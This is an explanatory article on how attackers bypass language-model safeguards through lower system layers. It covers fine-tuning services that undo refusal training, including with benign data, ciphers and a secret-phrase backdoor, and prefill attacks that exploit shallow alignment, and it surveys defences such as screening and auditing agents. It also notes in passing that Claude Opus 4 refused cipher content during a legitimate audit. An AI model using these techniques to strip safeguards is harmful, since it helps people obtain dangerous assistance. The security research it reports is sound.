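# How attackers bypass AI safeguards by moving to a lower layer of the system

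## The layers of a deployed language model and where safeguards sit

A layer-below attack on an AI system defeats a protection by acting on a layer beneath the one where the protection sits. For example, a company may train a chat model to refuse requests for help with weapons. If the company also sells a service that retrains the model on customers' own data, a customer may be able to use that service to remove the refusal behavior, without any clever wording. This is possible because the original training only protected against people who were limited to typing messages, and retraining changes the model's weights.

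A layer here means one level of a deployed AI system that relies on the levels below it. The top layer is the application that people see. The next is the programming interface, or API, through which software sends requests to the model, followed by the decoding step, which turns the model's output scores into text. The next two layers are the activations, which are the numbers the model computes while it processes a text, and the weights, which are the stored numbers that determine those computations. The bottom layer is the hardware.

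A safeguard is any measure, trained into a model or placed around it, that is meant to stop the model from giving harmful help. Developers have been adding safeguards as models become more capable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. An earlier update in the same series, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), describes the usual strategy as defence in depth, in which developers combine safeguards from training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage. This strategy works best when the safeguards fail independently, but an attacker who reaches a low enough layer can sometimes disable several at once.

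### An older question in computer security

Dieter Gollmann, who wrote a widely used textbook on computer security, gave designers a short list of questions to consider about any protection. METU OpenCourseWare's *Principles of Security*, teaching material from a Turkish university, reproduces the list. One question is which layer a security mechanism belongs in: applications, services, the operating system, its kernel (the core that controls everything else) or the hardware. The last is how to keep an attacker from "getting access to a layer below the protection mechanism".

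File permissions show why Gollmann asked his question. On a shared computer, the operating system keeps a record of who may open which file and checks it whenever a program tries to open one. This protects the files from anyone who goes through the operating system, but a thief can bypass the check by attaching the disk to another machine and reading the raw storage with recovery software. In 2007, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used the same scenario in its *Guide to Storage Encryption Technologies for End User Devices* to explain to federal agencies why they should encrypt stored data. According to the guide, forensic tools can recover information directly from the storage media and so circumvent the operating system's protections. Encryption prevents this by making the raw contents of the disk useless without a key, but someone then has to guard the key.

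According to the same guide, deleting a file usually leaves its contents on the disk, a detail that will matter for language models. The operating system marks the pointer to the file as deleted and stops listing the file, but the data remains until something overwrites it.

Frank Piessens, a computer scientist at KU Leuven, used the term "layer-below attacks" in *Security across abstraction layers* (2020). Engineers build computer systems in layers, each of which hides the details of the one beneath. This works very well for most purposes, since a programmer can tell what an application does from its source code alone. But Piessens argues that reading the code isn't enough to tell whether the application is secure, because an attacker may exploit details of lower layers that don't appear in it. Examples include side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from characteristics of the device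 running a computation, and fault injection, in which malicious software pushes hardware outside its safe operating conditions to cause errors. Piessens counts layer-below attacks among the most dangerous in the history of computing.

### One request, from the keyboard to the answer

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant how to make a nerve agent. Before the message reaches the model, the application adds the earlier conversation and a system prompt, a block of standing instructions from the application's developer. The system prompt might limit the assistant to questions about cooking or tell it to refuse dangerous requests. The system prompt and any rules the developer has written in ordinary code form the topmost safeguard. This safeguard depends on people reaching the model only through the application, because anyone who can call the API directly writes their own system prompt.

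Many providers run an input classifier at the API, a separate model that scores each request for harmfulness. If the score is above a threshold, the provider blocks the request before the main model runs. Because the classifier processes only text, its usefulness depends on whether the text reveals what the answer will be about and whether the main model is still the one the provider tested.

The provider's software then combines the system prompt, the conversation and the new message into one long string, using a chat template that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The software also splits the string into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The template matters for safety because models learn to refuse in a setting where the user's turn ends and an empty assistant turn begins, and the template is supposed to guarantee that setting. This depends on only the model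 writing in the assistant's turn, but some providers let customers write the opening of that turn, a feature called prefill.

The model then processes the tokens in a forward pass. It converts each token into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a long series of stages. Researchers also call these stages "layers", so we call them "network layers" to distinguish them from the layers of the whole system. The weights determine how each stage transforms the numbers, and the intermediate numbers are the activations.

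During next-token prediction training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of an existing text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the score of the token that actually came next. With enough text, the model learns chemistry as well as grammar. In refusal training, the developer then adjusts the same weights further so that the model declines harmful requests. This is the main safeguard at the level of the forward pass. Some providers add a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input instead of the text. Both safeguards work only if the weights are the ones the provider trained and nobody alters the activations while the model runs.

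The forward pass ends with a logit, a raw score, for every token in the model's vocabulary. The decoding software turns the logits z into probabilities p with a standard formula,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where the sum runs over all tokens j. It then picks a token, either the likeliest one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The answer grows in this way one token at a time, and every new token depends on those already written.

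At this step, whether the model refuses depends on the difference between token scores. In a toy case with two possible opening tokens, the one that begins a refusal has a logit of 5 and the one that begins a helpful answer has a logit of 2. The formula makes the refusal e³, or about 20, times as likely as the helpful answer, roughly 95% against 5%. Refusal training created the gap of 3. The decoding software does not distinguish safe tokens from unsafe ones, so anything that changes the gap before a token is drawn also changes the odds of a refusal. Decoding usually has no safeguard of its own, and the safeguards above and below it are built on the assumption that the software uses the model's scores unchanged.

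An output classifier may check the answer before the user gets it, either once it is complete or as it is generated. This relies on harmful content being recognisable in the text and on every answer passing through the check. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study of such arrangements by FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the whole pipeline as a wrapper around a model. In slightly simplified notation, let m be the model, q the user's request, f the input classifier with threshold s, and g the output classifier with threshold t. The user receives m(q) if f(q) < s and g(m(q)) < t, and otherwise receives an empty answer. The wrapper has the same form whatever m is, so a provider can put it around any model. It does not protect against a person who can run m directly, because their requests and answers never pass through f or g.

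This whole sequence runs on servers, which have the ordinary safeguards of a data centre, such as access controls, encryption and locked doors. All the layers above depend on the machines running the software and weights that the provider installed.

To compare safeguards, researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack, as scored by a stated judge. This rate depends heavily on how the attack is tested and scored. McKenzie and colleagues used two collections of harmful requests, one with 313 entries, and had a language model judge each answer against the original request rather than the attacker's disguised version. Only answers with the highest possible harmfulness score counted as successes. But an attack that made several attempts at a request succeeded if any one of them worked, and one method had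 40 attempts. The researchers also set their classifiers to turn away 15% of harmless requests, a rate they considered impractically high for most products, to give the defence every advantage. Because such choices change the percentages, the 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* includes the number of attempts in its finding that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half of the time when they had ten attempts.

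### Who can reach which layer

A threat model describes who the attacker is and what the attacker can do. In the lecture slides *Reflections on security by design*, Askarov (2025) includes which level of the stack the attacker is at. For a language model, this depends mostly on what kind of customer the attacker is.

| Who | What they can change | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Chat user | The wording of their own messages | System prompt, classifiers, refusal training |
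| API customer | System prompt, whole conversation, some decoding settings; with some providers also prefill | Classifiers, refusal training |
| Fine-tuning customer | Everything an API customer can, and the weights, indirectly, through training data | The provider's checks on training data, classifiers, whatever refusal training survives |
| Holder of open weights | Template, decoding, activations and weights, on their own machines | Only what the developer built into the weights |
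| Someone with access to the servers | Potentially everything, including the classifiers and the logs | Access controls, encryption, physical security |

A fine-tuning customer pays for a fine-tuning API, a service for retraining a model. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and change. A closed-weight model stays on the provider's servers, and outsiders can reach it only through an API or similar interface.

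The rows are a simplification because APIs differ. McKenzie and colleagues note that some APIs give customers the logits of generated tokens and that others permit prefill. Some providers also offer their moderation filter as a separate service, which lets an attacker work on the filter apart from the model. If an attacker can tell from the form of an error message whether the input classifier, the model or the output classifier stopped a request, they know which of them to work on next.

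AI auditors describe access with colours instead. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs to a system and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as some activations or token probabilities, and white-box access means full access to weights and activations, plus the ability to fine-tune. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) puts fine-tuning in the grey category. Fine-tuning is hard to classify because customers who do it change the weights without seeing them. The table sorts people by what they can alter, because that matters more for security than what they can see.

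According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators currently have only black-box access. They therefore test a model with about the same access as an API customer, and a good result in those tests is weak evidence of how the model would behave after a customer retrained it.

Protection drops most sharply when the weights leave the provider's servers. A fine-tuning customer still sends every request through the provider's machines, where classifiers can run. But anyone who has the weights can trivially disable or bypass filters that screen prompts and answers, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). They can also remove refusals without retraining the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) lists direct edits to the activations or the weights as alternatives to fine-tuning. An intruder who copies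 a closed model's weights can do everything that someone who downloaded an open model can.

### Where the analogy is loose

The comparison with file permissions is useful but has several limits. The most important is that a refusal is a learned tendency, whereas a permission check is a rule that the operating system enforces however the request is worded. A refusal often fails at its own layer when a user merely rephrases a request or sets it inside a story. People call such prompts jailbreaks, and most of them are not layer-below attacks, because the attacker uses only the message box. More and better refusal training may therefore help against a jailbreak but do nothing against a customer who can edit the weights.

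The tendency also seems to leave much of what the model learned earlier in place. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises a growing number of experiments as showing that safety behaviour from fine-tuning is shallow and easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. An experiment in *Who's asking?* (2024) suggests part of the reason. The researchers decoded text directly from activations in the middle of a model, skipping the remaining network layers. At the most successful network layer, the model answered 40% of a set of adversarial queries. The share rose to 55% when the researchers pooled the results from all the network layers after the thirteenth, so some queries that failed at the most successful layer were answered at others. Harmful information was often still present in the earlier network layers even when the model's final text was safe.

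A safeguard in a language model's weights is among the hardest to inspect, even though the weights are close to the bottom of the stack. A few lines of ordinary code at the API, which refuse a particular setting to every customer, may be far easier to verify. Designers of ordinary software can expect the opposite pattern, with simpler and more trustworthy controls at the lower levels. In *Access Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, Ross Anderson follows controls upwards from the hardware through the operating system to the application, and finds that they become more complex and less reliable.

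Attackers also gain access differently. The thief in NIST's example has to steal a computer, while someone who attacks a hosted model through a lower layer may need only an account and a credit card, because providers have offered paying customers fine-tuning, prefill and control over token scores for good reasons. It is an open question whether anyone checked which safeguards in the higher layers relied on customers not having this access.

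Some bypasses move sideways, to another model or input channel, instead of to a lower layer. If one model refuses a request, an attacker can send it to another with weaker safeguards, or split it into harmless-looking parts and send each to a different system. An attacker may also use a channel that the filters do not cover, such as an uploaded image when the classifier checks only typed text, or take material that one model produced for its own use and give it to a second model that treats it as its own. Closing off the lower layers does not stop these attacks.

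## Fine-tuning services that undo refusal training

A customer of a fine-tuning API uploads a file of example conversations. The provider trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer sends requests to that copy. The examples in the file determine how the weights change.

Companies pay for fine-tuning because it makes a model more reliable at a narrow job. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, lists uses such as classifying text, translating nuanced language and producing output in a particular format. The training file needs at least ten examples, and the guide recommends starting with 50.

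### How a small update can remove refusals

Each training example consists of a system prompt s, a user message u and the answer a that the customer wants the model to give. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, describe the training as a search for the change in the weights, Δθ, that minimises the loss

L(Δθ) = Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ).

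Here θ is the original weights, the sum runs over the customer's examples, and p is the probability that the changed model gives to the answer the customer wants. The model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Minimising the loss therefore makes each token of the wanted answer more likely, given the tokens before it. The provider's own refusal training often works the same way, with refusals as the wanted answers.

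The earlier toy case, in which a refusal opens with a logit of 5 and a helpful answer with a logit of 2, shows why a few examples can have a large effect. The helpful opening has a probability of about 4.7%, so if it is the target of a training example, the loss on that token is −log 0.047, or about 3.05. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's logit is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the target, which gives −0.95 for the helpful opening and +0.95 for the refusal. Training therefore raises the first logit and lowers the second, and the gradient is largest when the model is most likely to refuse. Once the helpful opening is 3 points ahead, the model complies about 95% of the time, the loss on the token is about 0.05, and further training on such examples has little effect.

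Fine-tuning can undo refusal training without teaching the model anything about weapons or fraud, because the model learned about those subjects in its original training. Whether it refuses depends heavily on the first few tokens of its answer. Refusals to very different requests tend to begin in similar ways, which may be why fine-tuning on a few requests also changes how the model responds to others.

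The loss also contains no term for keeping refusals. It covers only the customer's examples, so training can change any behavior that those examples do not exercise without affecting the loss. Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why refusals might weaken even when the customer does not intend this. The model may forget its earlier training as it learns something new, or training it to be more helpful may work against its training to be harmless.

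Many services restrict the size of the update. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning through its cloud platform, uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The provider keeps a large weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it then adds to W. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 64,000, or 0.4% as many. Training therefore takes fewer resources, but LoRA is not a safeguard, because removing refusals may need only a small change.

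### The first attacks on hosted models

Qi and colleagues at Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM and Stanford published their results in October 2023, soon after OpenAI began to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. They tested that model and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5.

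The researchers tried three kinds of training data. The first was openly harmful, pairing requests from an existing red-teaming collection with harmful answers. The second was meant to make the model put obedience first, without using toxic or sensitive language. The third consisted of Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets that developers commonly use to train models to follow instructions.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
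|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples promoting obedience (highest rate found) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. The researchers used each prompt both before and after training, so the prompts cannot explain the increases.

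Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Qi and colleagues noted that developers had used thousands or millions of examples to make these models safe, and concluded that the safety training of the time made relatively superficial changes. To their knowledge, none of their attacks triggered OpenAI's checks on training data.

The results for Alpaca and Dolly are less dramatic but concern far more people. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model as a tutor for high school students. If the company trusts the original safety training and does not test the result, it may unintentionally release a tutor that answers harmful requests.

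GPT-4 was stronger than GPT-3.5 Turbo and might have been harder to change. Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested this the following month in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023), as part of a red-teaming effort with OpenAI. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common method of refusal training.) They fine-tuned GPT-4 on 340 harmful requests with answers from a weaker model, then gave it 59 other requests that violated OpenAI's terms. One of the researchers labelled the answers without knowing which model had written them.

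The original GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 4 of the 59 requests (6.8%), and the fine-tuned version to 56 (94.9%). The four requests that the original answered were mild, including one for tax advice and one for an article promoting gambling. The fine-tuned version's count includes answers that gave the harmful information but also tried to dissuade the user.

The fine-tuned GPT-4 kept almost all of its abilities. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 82.0% to 81.3%, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 37% to 35%. The largest drop on the five benchmarks was three percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 69.0% on MMLU, so an attacker got a much more capable model by retraining GPT-4 than by using GPT-3.5. A weaker model had written the training examples, which is good evidence that they taught GPT-4 willingness more than knowledge.

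Zhan and colleagues put the cost of repeating their work at under $245, more than half of it for paying people to write the requests. They had to estimate the price of training because OpenAI did not yet sell GPT-4 fine-tuning openly. The fine-tuned model answered ten of 16 harder requests at once and the other six after some further conversation, so the training had not removed every refusal.

After hearing of the results, OpenAI began to filter some harmful training inputs, but the file Zhan and colleagues used still passed. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) reports that the filter did block the openly harmful datasets the researchers tried on GPT-4. But their benign datasets passed and raised the model's average harmfulness score from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5.

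OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of models due for retirement, gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the models used in these experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and for their fine-tuned versions.

### Data that looks harmless

Attackers have since had more reason to avoid openly harmful examples, because moderation models can easily detect them. In *Attack via Overfitting*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) showed that an attacker can do nearly as well without them. They fine-tuned ten models, five open-weight and five from OpenAI, on ten benign question-and-answer pairs. They tested the models on AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and had a language model judge whether each answer would be useful, not just whether it sounded willing.

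The average attack success rate was 94.84%, compared with 97.25% for openly harmful training data. For GPT-4.1, the newest of the OpenAI models, it was 95.96%. Xie and colleagues also used a moderation model to check the ten pairs for subtle signs of harmful intent, and it gave them the lowest possible score, the same as for ordinary data.

As a control, the researchers fine-tuned the same models on 52,000 ordinary pairs from Alpaca, which produced an average success rate of 38.68%. Ordinary data weakened refusals considerably, but data an attacker had prepared for that purpose weakened them much more, with a tiny fraction of the examples.

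Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, used a different method on 16 models. Just 1,000 benign samples were enough for the 13 open-weight models, which ranged from 0.6 billion to 72 billion parameters. The researchers used the full dataset for the other three, two of Google's Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, because the companies do not let customers retrain all of a model's weights. Safety scores on three collections of harmful requests fell by about 50 percentage points on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score on AdvBench fell from 99.62% to 54.04%.

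Guo and colleagues also checked how much of this came from fine-tuning itself. With Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the AdvBench score only from 94.42% to 88.46%, while their data lowered it to 33.65%. But on Sorry-Bench, another collection of requests, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score from 78.86% to 34.77%. How safe a model appears after harmless training therefore depends heavily on which requests the tester chooses.

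A model can score lower on safety without becoming more useful to an attacker. Guo and colleagues did not try to preserve the models' general abilities, so some of the answers may have been poor. Xie and colleagues provide stronger evidence about usefulness because their judge considered whether an answer was detailed enough to act on.

Results also vary between models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested a range of published attacks under the same conditions. They confirmed that benign samples alone can weaken the safety training of chat models. But some other attacks that worked on earlier models were no longer effective on recent ones, and larger models were not consistently easier or harder to attack.

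### What the provider's defences cover

A provider can screen the uploaded file, change the training, test the fine-tuned model, filter its answers and choose which customers to serve.

Screening the fine-tuning data can stop an attack before training begins. Qi and colleagues tested several tools on their 100 openly harmful examples. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, and two others, Perspective and Detoxify, did worse on the requests. GPT-4, instructed to apply the usage policies, gave all 100 examples the highest harmfulness score. The early failures were therefore partly due to weak tools, and a provider could do much better with a strong model.

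Better screening tools help less when the training data contains no openly harmful text. None of the systems that Qi and colleagues tried, including GPT-4, flagged the ten examples that promoted obedience. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) also notes that filtering does not stop data that is not overtly harmful but still moves the model away from its safe behavior. A provider could reject everything that might weaken refusals, but it would then also reject Alpaca, Dolly and many files from honest customers. Screening also requires the provider to inspect data that customers may want to keep private.

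#### Mixing in safety data

The provider controls the training run, so it can add its own examples of harmful requests with refusals. This supplies what the customer's loss lacks. If C is the customer's data and S the safety data, the training now minimises

Σ over C of −log p(a | s, u) + Σ over S of −log p(a | s, u),

and a model that stops refusing the requests in S pays for it in the second sum. The provider does not have to recognise an attack for this to help.

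Qi and colleagues found that adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data made the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo less harmful, but in every case it remained less safe than before fine-tuning. Adding 100 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones lowered the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. Ten safety examples lowered the rate for the obedience data from 87.3% to 13.0%. For Alpaca, 500 safety examples lowered it from 31.8% to 19.7%, but with 1,000 it was slightly higher, at 22.1%.

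Adding safety data to fine-tuning also has drawbacks. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) says that Lisa, one method that uses such data, needs large curated datasets and a lot of computation. The added examples may also make the model worse at the task an honest customer is paying to train it for, a trade-off that Qi and colleagues left for others to measure.

The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes another proposed change to training, a "Bayesian data scheduler" that gives each customer example more or less weight in the loss according to its estimated safety. This is less drastic than rejecting a file, but it depends on a sound estimate of which examples are safe, and the benign attacks make that hard to get.

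A provider can also train the model to resist harmful fine-tuning before customers have access to it. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* proposes two techniques for use during safety training. One stabilizes the internal representations behind the model's answers, and the other changes how the weights respond to harmful training. Neither requires access to customers' data or changes to the fine-tuning service. Protecting downloadable weights is harder because the attacker controls the whole training run.

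#### Testing the fine-tuned model

Testing the fine-tuned model addresses the weakness of screening because it measures what the training did, not what the file looked like. According to OpenAI's guide, the company tests each fine-tuned model in 13 safety categories, including illicit advice, self-harm instructions and hate. Each category has a threshold for failed answers, and OpenAI blocks deployment if the model exceeds it. The customer then receives a message naming the failed categories, which helps honest customers fix the problem but also helps attackers improve.

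A test like this can catch the drift that Qi and colleagues found with Alpaca if its questions resemble the ones on which the model has become less safe. It works poorly against a backdoor, which is harmful behavior that appears only under a condition the attacker keeps secret. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless a secret phrase accompanied them. The model's harmfulness rate was 4.2% on plain requests, close to the original model's 1.8%, but 63.3% when the phrase was added. The experiment also shows a limit of safety data, since a model can learn to refuse in general and still comply under a condition that the safety examples do not include.

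If a model fails, the provider can try to repair it instead of discarding it. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* explains that this is difficult because the provider may not know which examples caused the damage or how they altered the model, and because the customer may fine-tune the repaired model again on different data.

#### Filtering answers and vetting customers

Input and output classifiers can still check a fine-tuned model's traffic, because the customer's training changes only the model. A harmful answer in plain English is as recognisable to them as before.

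A customer can get around the output classifier by training the model to answer in a cipher, because the classifier then receives only the encoded text. A provider could block unintelligible answers, but some customers have good reasons to fine-tune models on unusual formats or rare languages. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor et al., 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, showed that judging training samples or conversations one at a time cannot be enough to prevent such attacks.

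Vetting customers gives the provider information it can't get from the training data or the model. A known company with a contract has more to lose than an anonymous account, and the provider can ask what the fine-tuned model is for. Vetting also makes repeated attempts harder. When anyone can open an account and a job costs less than $0.20, closing one account does little. But vetting cannot reveal a compromised account, and an honest customer who weakens refusal training by accident, by uploading a dataset like Alpaca, will pass any background check. Qi and colleagues did not test vetting because they assumed the attacker already had permission to fine-tune.

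Responsibility for what a fine-tuned model writes is less clear. *Safety at One Shot* argues that providers are directly responsible because they run the training and serve the answers. In 2023, Qi and colleagues thought it unclear whether anyone would be legally liable, and noted that a customer's fine-tuning might break the causal link to the original developer.

### Auditing the whole job

If individual examples and conversations reveal too little, a provider can examine the training file, the original model and the fine-tuned model together. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave this task to an AI agent. The agent could read the training data, question both models, run a safety test and write code. It then scored the risk of the fine-tuning job from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted scores above a chosen threshold as detections.

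Ciphers show most clearly why combining these sources helps. In one audit, the agent worked out a cipher from three training examples and used it to send a harmful question to both the original and the fine-tuned model. The original model gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer in the same cipher, which the agent decoded. An ordinary safety test would have missed this because nobody would have known to ask questions in that cipher.

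The researchers used five benign fine-tuned models and eight attacks from earlier studies, all of which had got past the moderation of training data. They ran 20 audits of each model with each set of tools, using Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent. The more capable Claude Opus 4 was unsuitable because its safeguards made it refuse to work with explicit cipher content.

| What the agent could use | Attacks detected at a 1% false positive rate |
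|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| Standard safety test | 19.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% |
| Training data, questions and a safety test adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the full dataset and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

Access to the data made the largest difference because the agent could learn from it what to look for, and the agent could then confirm its suspicion with the adapted safety test. The summaries helped with an attack in which only 1% of the examples were harmful, since an agent that reads a few lines of a long file will probably miss the harmful ones. With all the tools, the agent detected each of the eight attacks at least some of the time.

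The figure of 56.2% needs some care because there were only 100 audits of benign models for each set of tools, so a 1% false positive rate means one false alarm. With no false alarms allowed, the agent with all the tools detected only 6.2% of attacks, while the agent with training data, questions and the adapted test still detected 45.3%. Detection was higher when a second agent reviewed ten separate audits before giving a final score. Using only the training data and questions, it detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same access.

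Even a 1% false positive rate could be a burden. If a provider ran 10,000 fine-tuning jobs and ten were malicious, an auditor with these rates would catch five or six of them and raise about 100 false alarms. Someone would have to review every flagged job, or honest customers would lose their models.

Some of the false alarms involved models whose safeguards had in fact weakened. A model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent or useful. The agent also found weakened safeguards in the model trained on Alpaca, as Qi and colleagues had two years earlier. Egler and colleagues counted these models as benign because nobody had meant any harm, but a provider might still want to stop them. They also point out that a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers out of almost any model, so such answers are weak evidence that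 the customer caused the problem.

An attacker who knows about the auditing agent can use data that the agent cannot interpret or add statements that the file is safe. The researchers tried to distract the agent and failed, but they expect that a sophisticated attacker might succeed. The audits also lasted only around 20 turns and did not examine the models' activations. Longer audits with access to the activations might find more.

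A provider that uses auditing still has reasons to use the other defences. Li and colleagues tested attacks against defences that act before, during or after fine-tuning, and found that a defence from one stage rarely worked against attacks from another.

### OpenAI's withdrawal and the services that remain

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that researchers used for most of these attacks on hosted models. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July, it stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

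OpenAI will keep existing fine-tuned models running until it retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, so a customer who fine-tunes one of them on the last possible day will have about a week to use the result. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown.

OpenAI explained the withdrawal of self-serve fine-tuning in an email to developers, quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, an article for the software company Tessl. It said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting them is now "cheaper and faster", and that fewer customers need fine-tuning. OpenAI does not describe the withdrawal in the email as a safety measure, although ending the service will remove a way of attacking its models. One customer who quoted the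 notice on OpenAI's forum, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, complained that the decision hurt the main appeal of the company's services.

Some of the same models will remain open to fine-tuning for longer on Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft (2026) published its schedule in February 2026, before OpenAI's announcement. Existing customers could fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini until at least the end of September 2026 and use the fine-tuned models until 31 March 2027. For GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini, Microsoft planned to allow fine-tuning until it retired the base model, and to keep the fine-tuned versions running for another year.

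Sawers reported in May 2026 that business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini models through its Vertex AI cloud service and Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock.

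## Prefill: letting the user write the start of the answer

With prefill, a customer sends a conversation that ends with the first words of the model's answer, and the model continues from there. Developers mostly use this to control the format. If a program needs a list in JSON, a common data format, the developer can start the answer with an opening bracket. The model then usually continues with the list, whereas it might otherwise begin with an introductory sentence that the program can't read. Prefill is also useful for finishing an answer that reached a length limit or keeping a fictional character's voice consistent.

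Providers can offer prefill with almost no work. The chat template already ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the provider's software only has to place the customer's text after it. But nothing in the resulting string shows that the customer wrote those words, so the model processes them exactly like words it generated itself.

### Why a forced opening skips the refusal

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, describe prefill as a small change to the usual process of generating text. Normally, the decoding software draws each token yₜ from the model's distribution P, given the request x and the tokens so far:

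yₜ ~ P(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

With prefill, the customer fixes the first k tokens as ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ, and the software draws its first token at position k + 1:

yₖ₊₁ ~ P(· | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ).

The weights are the same in both cases, so all of the refusal training is still there. Whether it has any effect depends on what it taught the model to do after position k. The probability of a whole harmful answer h₁, …, hₙ is a product:

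P(h₁, …, hₙ | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, …, hₙ | x, h₁).

Refusal training can make this product small by shrinking only the first factor. In the earlier toy case, the helpful opening had a probability of 4.7%. Suppose the model gives the harmful answer 90% of the time after such an opening. A tester who sends ordinary requests will see a harmful answer about 4.2% of the time and may conclude that the model is fairly safe. If a customer supplies the opening, the first factor becomes 1 and the rate rises to 90%.

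A user who can only send messages can ask the model to begin its answer a certain way, but the model still has to generate that beginning and can refuse instead. Prefill lets the user write the first tokens of the answer, where most refusals happen, so the model doesn't generate them.

### How deep refusal training goes

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how much refusal training changes a model at each position in an answer. (Qi had also led the 2023 study of fine-tuning attacks.) They compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the base models, which have had no refusal training. They took 330 harmful requests, had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers, and fed these answers to both versions. At each position k they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions,

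Dₖ = Σᵥ P_chat(v) log [P_chat(v) / P_base(v)],

where v runs over the vocabulary and both probabilities depend on the request and the harmful answer up to that point. The divergence is zero if the two models make the same predictions. If the chat model gives a refusal token 95% and the base model gives it 5%, with the remainder on one other token, the divergence is about 2.65. If the figures are 6% and 5%, it is about 0.001.

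The divergence between the chat and base models was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat models predicted the next token much as the base models did. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues) also finds that safety training changes the model mostly at early token positions and leaves later ones close to the base model.

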